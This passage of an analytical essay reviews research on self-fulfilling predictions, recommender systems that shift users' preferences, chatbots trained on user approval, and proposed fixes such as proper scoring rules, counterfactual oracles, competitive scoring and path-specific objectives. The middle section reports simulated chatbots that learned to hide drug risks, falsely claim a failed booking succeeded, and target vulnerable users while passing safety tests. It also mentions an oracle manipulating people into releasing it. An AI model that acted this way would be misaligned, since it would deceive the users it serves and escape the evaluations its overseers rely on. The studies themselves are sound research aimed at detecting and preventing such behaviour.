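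The strategy earned about the same total reward as a simple alternative that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session, then used whichever source had done best. The small gain from polarising a user may explain this. If the strongly left-wing user's preferences never changed, 30 left-wing articles would produce 12 clicks on average. Suppose the program instead showed 15 right-wing articles, which raised the user's interest in left-wing articles to the 75% maximum, and then 15 left-wing articles. It would get an average of 1.5 clicks from the first half and 11.25 from the second, or 12.75 in total. Even so, the program consistently learned to polarise users when the researchers retrained it.

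Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy. Their result shows what a sufficiently good learner would do in this small world, where a simple rule determines how opinions change. A commercial system has to learn about millions of users whose opinions also change for many other reasons, so it may never discover such a strategy.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. In the simulation, users gradually adopt tastes they expect to be easier to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, so they are easier to keep engaged.

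| Measure of the items users chose | Immediate engagement | Engagement over time |
|---|---|---|
| Value by users' current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Value by users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Value by the tastes users would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The recommender that planned ahead produced 31% more engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. Someone looking only at engagement would have concluded that it served users better. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less, so optimising only for the present reduces this kind of influence without eliminating it.

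Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that not all real settings will be like this. Because people's tastes change anyway, they didn't count every change as harmful, and they compared the results with what would have happened under random recommendations. In 2022 they wrote that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

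### What audits of YouTube measure

Evidence from real platforms is less alarming than the simulations, but it mostly concerns a different question. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared automated accounts that copied a user's viewing choices with accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan, and the difference was small for centrist users (an effect size below 0.2) and larger for more partisan ones. If anything, the recommender moderated what people watched, and the more partisan viewing came from the users' own choices.

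Other studies of YouTube have reached conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that Ledwich and Zaitsev analysed 800 political channels and found that YouTube's recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral content over radical content. Another study found that YouTube favoured popular videos over extreme ones. But the survey also describes studies that found filter bubbles, in which recommendations mostly matched users' existing views, particularly among users on the right. These conflicting results weaken Sharadin's example, a YouTube audit he cites as evidence that recommendations change what people want.

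A study that uses automated accounts can measure what YouTube recommends, but not how a person would react to months of those recommendations, because the accounts have no preferences to change. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the program polarised left-wing users by showing them right-wing articles. A study that measured only the articles' politics could mistake this phase for moderation. Such a study could also wrongly conclude that a recommender had polarised someone, when it showed that person increasingly partisan videos because their views had changed for other reasons.

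Researchers could measure preference change more directly by randomly assigning people to different recommenders and asking about their views, away from the platform, before and afterwards. To show that training had exploited any effect they found, they would also need to know whether the recommender would have chosen differently if its choices hadn't affected anyone's preferences.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

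The evidence that models can learn to find and exploit influence through training is stronger for language models, although it also comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users, other language models supplied the users' ratings, and training made highly rated responses more likely.

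The reward in this experiment is approval rather than accuracy. The experiment is still relevant to preference predictors, because a developer could judge a predictor by whether patients later approve of its suggestions.

In one setting, users asked for advice about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug for the first time. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead would enjoy it, at least at first, and give later responses better ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. It therefore got better ratings by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic if it applies to every user.

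In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip by asking, for instance, about the weather in New York. The false claim earned a good rating although the user still had no ticket. Models now often act through tools, so the assumption that they only issue predictions holds less often.

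#### Targeting a small minority

Most people might disapprove of a chatbot that encouraged a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which users discussed personal problems and only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice.

The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users because this earned more reward than treating everyone the same way. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve only of responsible advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone responsible advice earns 98 approvals, and encouraging everyone earns two. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can earn all 100. The researchers' first descriptions of the vulnerable users implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. When the descriptions left this out, the chatbot still learned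 to target them because it could identify them from other details.

This makes the behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking.

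The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, and it almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't reliably reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these justifications don't establish that the chatbot intended to manipulate people. Better evidence is that it behaved differently towards otherwise identical users when one was described as vulnerable and the other as independent.

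#### How far the result extends

Training produced similar harmful behaviour in another family of models, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion parameters. But the users were simulated, and real people might notice the manipulation, stop using the chatbot, or rate it badly when they discovered they had no ticket. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of people would respond like the simulated users. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) with human evaluators, in which training on people's judgements led models to mislead them about the answers to factual and coding questions.

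Most of the conversations involved only one or two responses from the chatbot. The researchers also tried optimising over as many as ten, but training became unstable, and they didn't see a significant increase in harmful behaviour. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can learn to exploit tendencies people already have, but provide little evidence that it can learn to change someone's preferences gradually over months.

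A preference predictor trained on patients' approval could still have a similar problem in a single conversation. Suppose it could identify the two patients in 100 who would readily agree with whatever it suggested. It could suggest the treatment they were most likely to approve of afterwards, and give everyone else an honest prediction. Its average accuracy would look good, and the hospital would have to examine those patients' conversations to discover this.

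## Removing the reward for making predictions true

Sharadin wants clinicians to have no reason to shape patients' preferences for the sake of a model's accuracy, and wants the model to be "manifestly, provably not incentivized" to shape them. He doesn't describe how to meet either demand, and the available remedies all have drawbacks.

### Paying people for outcomes

naviHealth judged its case managers partly by how closely patients' stays matched the predicted length. The simplest remedy is to drop that target and judge staff by how patients fare, for instance whether they can dress and walk a month after going home. A case manager then gains nothing by sending someone home on the predicted date.

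This works only if someone other than the staff measures the outcome, preferably without knowing the forecast. Otherwise a clinician could record "able to dress" as generously as Ana's teacher marked her essay. The outcome also has to be one the patient values. If a hospital paid doctors for survival alone, they would have a reason to keep comatose patients on ventilators the patients would have refused.

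Outcomes also depend on how ill the patients already were, so a doctor paid for recoveries may avoid the sickest people. The usual correction is to compare the results with a forecast for similar patients. The hospital then has no reason to make the forecast come true, but it does have a reason to overstate its patients' risk of death. Suppose a model predicts 20 deaths among a hospital's 100 patients, and 20 die. If staff record more diagnoses for each patient, the model may predict 25 deaths, and the hospital will appear to have prevented five.

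Removing the accuracy target would not remove an insurer's incentive to shorten stays, because UnitedHealth gained from short stays whether or not anyone had predicted them. The government would instead have to make early discharge expensive for insurers, perhaps by fining them whenever an outside reviewer finds that they stopped paying too soon.

### Separating forecasters from those who act

A hospital can also separate the people responsible for a model's accuracy from the people who treat patients. The doctor in Sharadin's dialogue would have no reason to produce gruesome pictures of surgery if nobody on her ward saw the model's score. The separation has to include managers, since whoever bought the model has reason to want it to look good and may also write the protocol for using it.

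Separation removes the motive to make predictions come true, but many predictions become self-fulfilling without that motive. Captain Deployment had no stake in the crime software's record, and doctors who withdraw life support after a poor prognosis have nothing to gain from being right. King and Mertens warn that separation can also leave no one accountable for the outcome. A hospital can avoid this by letting someone with no stake in the model's accuracy see both the forecasts and the treatment that followed.

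### Payments that never reward a death

When the same doctor predicts and treats, the two roles cannot be separated. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, look for payments that give forecasters no incentive to do harm, even when they can influence the outcome. Their examples of the risk are a prediction market on terrorist attacks, which could reward someone for carrying one out, and a company's internal market on a product launch, which could reward sabotage.

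A bonus for good outcomes can solve the problem in a simple case. Suppose a hospital pays a doctor $100 for each forecast, minus $100 times its Brier loss. If she forecasts an 80% chance of death, she earns $96 if the patient dies and $36 if the patient recovers, so a death earns her $60 more. If the hospital adds a $100 bonus whenever a patient recovers, she earns $136 for a recovery and still $96 for a death. The same bonus works for every forecast, because a death can never raise her accuracy payment by more than $100. It also doesn't distort a forecast that has no influence on the outcome, since the bonus doesn't depend on what she predicted.

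Shi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the cost of such a scheme relative to an ordinary one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. The hospital also has to know which outcome it wants. That is easy when the choice is between death and recovery, but there is no correct answer to whether a patient should prefer radiation or surgery, so such a bonus can't protect patients from a preference predictor.

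### Why proper scoring rules fail

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect a better score by reporting anything other than her real estimate. The Brier loss is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both guarantees assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. We can see why by splitting the expected Brier loss into two parts. If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, then

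expected loss = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when q is 50%. The second measures how inaccurate the forecast is. A forecaster with no influence can reduce only the second part, so she does best by reporting q. A forecaster whose report changes q can also reduce the first part by making the event more predictable.

Suppose doctors treat patients slightly less intensively when the forecast chance of death is higher, so that each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the actual chance by 0.2 points. If 70% of patients would die after a forecast of 70%, the forecaster still scores best by reporting about 77%, and 71% of patients then die.

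In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always gives an honest forecast the best score when forecasts can influence outcomes. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster expects once people have reacted to it. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, people could react in a way that makes that forecast the only honest one while a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reactions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly zero.

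The exaggeration is also limited in size. With two outcomes and the Brier loss, if each extra percentage point in the forecast changes the outcome's chance by at most 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most 10 points. In simulations with two outcomes, the largest errors reached the limit as long as each extra point changed the chance by no more than half a point.

#### Two outcomes and three

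A hospital that asks only whether a patient will die could, in theory, use a much better scoring rule than the Brier loss. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for two outcomes, some scoring rule always keeps the exaggeration as small as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react. The rule's penalty for misreporting rises exponentially with the forecast, so it quickly outweighs anything the model gains by influencing the outcome.

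Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has very uneven stakes. A small mistake near 67% could cost an expert millions of dollars, and the same mistake near 50% only a few cents. A model trained this way might become much worse at forecasting the cases where the penalty for mistakes is small. Hospitals also often violate the assumption that there is a limit on how sharply outcomes respond to forecasts. If a protocol withholds intensive care from everyone with a forecast of 80% or more, moving from 79% to 80% can completely change a patient's fate.

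With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the exaggeration arbitrarily small, even in theory. When the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. This matters for coma, where a family needs a forecast that distinguishes death, survival with severe disability, and a good recovery. A hospital could ask only about death, but the forecast would then leave out how well a survivor would recover, and the decision often depends on that.

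In simulations with five outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random patterns of reaction to forecasts. They found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them and stopped the remaining searches because they took too long. The average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, roughly the distance produced by overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. Because the patterns were all simple linear ones, the result shows that errors of this size are possible but doesn't establish how large they would be in hospitals.

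*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs a simple class of scoring rules that don't reward manipulation. The result covers yes-or-no forecasts under a particular model of how people react to them.

### A correct forecast of death

Even an honest forecast can be harmful. Suppose that 100 comatose patients all get the same forecast, and that with continued treatment 20 would recover and 80 would die. Doctors withdraw life support from any patient whose forecast chance of death is 95% or more.

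| | Forecast of 80% | Forecast of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| What doctors do | Continue treatment | Withdraw life support |
| Deaths among 100 patients | 80 | 100 |
| Is the forecast correct? | Yes | Yes |
| Brier loss | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average payment for accuracy | $84 | $100 |
| Average payment with the $100 recovery bonus | $104 | $100 |

Both forecasts are fixed points. The forecast of 100% is correct because treatment stops, and 20 patients die who would otherwise have lived. Requiring honesty doesn't rule out that forecast, and rewarding accuracy favours it. The recovery bonus makes the other forecast more rewarding because it ties payment to how patients fare.

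Periodic retraining avoids rewarding influence, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market does something similar if each trader is too small to affect the price much. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts, but their starting point, not the score, determines which forecast they reach. So they don't search for predictable outcomes, but they can still lead to bad ones. For example, a hospital that starts with a forecast of 80% will stay there, while one that trains its first model on patients whose doctors withdrew life support will start and remain at 100%.

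This limits the value of the assurance Sharadin asks for, because a model with no incentive to influence anyone could still produce the forecast that causes 20 deaths.

### Scoring only hidden forecasts

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring a model only on answers that nobody reads. The paper considers a hypothetical, extremely intelligent system that only answers questions and might use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it. But the design could also apply to an ordinary prognostic model.

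Each time the model makes a forecast, a random process decides whether to hide it. Usually people see the forecast and the model gets no score. Occasionally the forecast goes only to an automatic system, which waits for the outcome and scores it. Since nobody sees the scored forecasts before the outcome, the model can't improve its score by influencing readers. If the scoring rule is proper, the model does best by forecasting what it expects to happen when the forecast stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a model scored this way a counterfactual oracle.

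The displayed forecasts may then be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for displayed ones. This kind of error can be welcome in a medical warning, because doctors want to know what will happen if they don't respond, so that they can prevent it.

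#### A clinical version and its cost

A hospital could hide the forecast for a random 5% of its comatose patients and score the model only on those patients. The model would then learn to predict what happens when doctors make decisions without seeing its forecast. But those doctors might still withdraw life support because of their own pessimism, and the model would learn to predict that as well.

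To obtain the 80% forecast in the coma example, the hospital would have to continue treating the hidden patients. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone gives the treatment when the answer is hidden. Continuing treatment could mean keeping coma patients alive against their wishes or their families'. Leaving those patients out would be right, but the remaining ones might differ from them in ways that affect recovery.

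Hiding a good forecast also deprives patients of its benefits, as a holdout group does, and a small hidden group provides little evidence. If a hospital treats 1,000 comatose patients a year, hides the forecasts for 50 of them, and 26% of those 50 recover, the hidden group will include 13 recoveries a year. Ruling out a false positive rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 recoveries, which would take roughly 230 years to collect.

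*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the forecast is hidden only within the model's planning. The model calculates what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so no real patient has to go without one. This avoids the ethical problem, but the calculation has to be right, and a hospital has little data for learning it if its records contain no patients treated after a poor forecast.

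The design also fails if information leaks. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second system the same question when the first system's answer is hidden, because people may then act on the second answer. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it scored a model on hidden forecasts but based contract renewal on the accuracy of the displayed ones, because this would again reward the model for influencing outcomes.

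Hiding the prediction is much less of a drawback for a preference predictor, because researchers can ask people what they want before showing it to them. Training the predictor only on those answers comes close to what Sharadin demands.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider restricting a model to a short list of permitted answers. This could stop a powerful system from composing a manipulative message, but an answer can still be self-fulfilling because people read it, and almost any list would include answers like "This patient will die."

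### Making predictors compete

Another way to avoid self-fulfilling predictions is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is correct. If the model predicts 90%, the patient gets extra care and the risk falls to 20%, but if it predicts 20%, the patient gets no extra care and the risk stays at 90%. The model scores best by predicting exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care.

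Suppose the unit instead asks for the risk both with and without extra care. If the model accurately reports 20% and 90%, the unit provides the care, and the expected Brier loss is 0.16. But the model can score better by reporting a 95% risk with extra care. The unit then withholds the care, so this false forecast is never tested. Without the care, 90% of these patients die, and the 90% forecast has a loss of only 0.09.

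Hudson solves this by using at least two predictors and scoring each one relative to the others. With two, each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. A more predictable outcome improves both predictors' accuracy equally, so neither gains by steering the unit towards one. The unit also has to follow a rule such as acting on the most favourable forecast for each option. If both predictors forecast a 95% risk with extra care when the true risk is 20%, either can win by forecasting 20%. The unit then provides the care, and the accurate predictor's expected loss is 0.16 while the other's is 0.72. Exaggerating the benefits of a bad option also fails, because the unit would try that option and the more accurate predictor would win.

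Hudson proves that under these conditions the decision-maker chooses the option she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities, and that only this kind of competitive scoring achieves this without a reward that favours particular outcomes. By contrast, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies how to reward a single expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. According to Hudson, the expert's reward in their approach is proportional to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker, so someone must first assign a value to every outcome.

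#### Toy experiments and shared mistakes

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately let training take account of how predictions affected the decision-maker's choice. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results continued to improve. When a model had already learned to manipulate the choice, making two slightly different predictions from that model compete reduced the manipulation faster than retraining it without any reward for influence.

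The main proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Two coma models trained on the same hospital's records might both estimate that patients with a certain test result have no chance of recovery, because doctors had always withdrawn life support from such patients. Both models would honestly forecast certain death with or without treatment, and neither could improve its score by correcting the other. Competition makes predictors report their actual estimates, but it doesn't give them evidence that they all lack.

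The options also need precise descriptions. If "continue treatment" covers both intensive and half-hearted care, a pessimistic forecast can still influence which one the patient gets. Hudson shows how to search efficiently through many detailed options, but a doctor's enthusiasm is hard to specify in advance.

If its assumptions hold, the method provides the kind of assurance Sharadin wants for decisions between treatments. It doesn't directly protect patients' preferences. If hearing a prediction changes what a patient wants, that influence will remain unless the options the predictors forecast include the change.

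### Changing what training rewards

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, aim to remove a program's incentive to influence "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. They train the program so that it gains nothing by changing those beliefs, instead of trying to define which beliefs people should have.

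In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a program has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary program pushes her into the river and takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues treat her position as delicate and calculate each action's reward as if she had stayed on the path. Pushing her then gains nothing, so the program takes the long route. If she falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one, so it still responds to changes in her position but has no incentive to cause them.

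For a preference predictor, this would mean scoring each prediction against what the patient would have said without hearing it. The simplest method, which Farquhar and colleagues call a fixed state, is to record the patient's answer before she hears the prediction. They also suggest estimating how her preferences would have developed under a default policy, or under a simple rule for how preferences normally change.

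They tested all three versions on the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues. Readers' interests changed less than with ordinary training, and accuracy barely fell. But the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so their interests still drifted somewhat, even when the program chose articles at random.

#### Whether this is the assurance Sharadin wants

The causal diagrams in Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper were already evidence against Sharadin's claim that researchers can't show that a model lacks an incentive to shape preferences. Farquhar and colleagues, whom he also cites, go further and prove that a program optimal for their objective has no incentive to control the delicate part of its environment. The remaining influence is a side effect, which Sharadin accepts.

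But the proof is about a diagram of causes and effects, so somebody has to show that the diagram matches the hospital. The program's designers also have to observe what patients want, estimate what they would have wanted otherwise, and decide which of their attitudes count as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify the quantity the method needs for effects over more than one step, although a simulation can. The assurance is therefore weaker for a tool that talks to someone for months than for a single prediction, and Sharadin's worry is most serious for that kind of tool.

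The method also makes a program safe only if its side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove. For example, if the articles a reader finds most interesting also radicalise him, a program with no incentive to change his views would still recommend them.

#### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll and colleagues try to limit the influence itself. They train a model on records of what users chose, and use it to predict how a new recommender would change users' tastes before anyone deploys it. They then compare the predicted tastes with ones they consider safe, such as those expected under random recommendations. They penalise the recommender by the difference between how much users would value their chosen items with the predicted tastes and how much they would value the same items with the safe tastes. In simulations,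 recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

A shift penalty catches harmful side effects that a path-specific objective would allow, but it also penalises harmless changes, because no list of safe changes is complete. A patient who learns from a prediction tool that dialysis is possible at home may change her mind for a good reason, and the penalty would still count against the tool. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a program's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. Removing the incentive is often better, since people should be free to respond to good arguments. Sharadin asks for no incentive at all, but a shift penalty rewards a system for keeping preferences near the safe ones. The penalty also depends on an accurate model of how users change, which Carroll and colleagues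 tested only on simulated people.

#### Moving models between environments

Krueger and colleagues move programs between copies of the environment before the programs can benefit from changes they have made, a method they call context swapping. A hospital group could do something similar by rotating competing predictors of patients' preferences among its hospitals. If one predictor made patients at a hospital easier to predict, the next predictor there would get the benefit.

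The copies of the environment must be independent, and there must be enough of them that no program returns to an earlier copy before the next selection. Farquhar and colleagues explain that reusing the same copies only weakens the incentive. In their own run of the news-site simulation, swapping at first slowed learning, which reduced the change in readers' interests, but it eventually improved accuracy and led to more change.

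Context swapping also can't help when a prediction affects the same case on which it is scored. If a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw life support, the patient dies and the model is rewarded for accuracy before it moves to another hospital. Context swapping addresses only delayed rewards, so it falls well short of the proof Sharadin wants.

### What regulators require in 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

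This duty does not apply yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which included medical devices in the original Act.

Even once it applies, the clause will miss some of the worst cases. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' example, a radiotherapy model causes harm without learning anything after release. In King and Mertens's terms, the clause targets outcome feedback loops, in which distorted results change later predictions, but not credibility loops, in which those results only make people trust the predictions more. Article 15 also requires developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, and a self-fulfilling prediction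 can inflate that figure.

A company generally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For AI software, the FDA also accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the updates it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again.

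How well this protects patients depends on the tests in the plan. If the plan required only good calibration and a high AUC on recent patients, the retrained radiotherapy model would pass, because its forecasts are correct for patients who no longer get the treatment. A company could instead commit to testing each update on patients whose care didn't depend on the model and reporting how many patients lose a treatment afterwards. The FDA could ask for both before authorising the plan.
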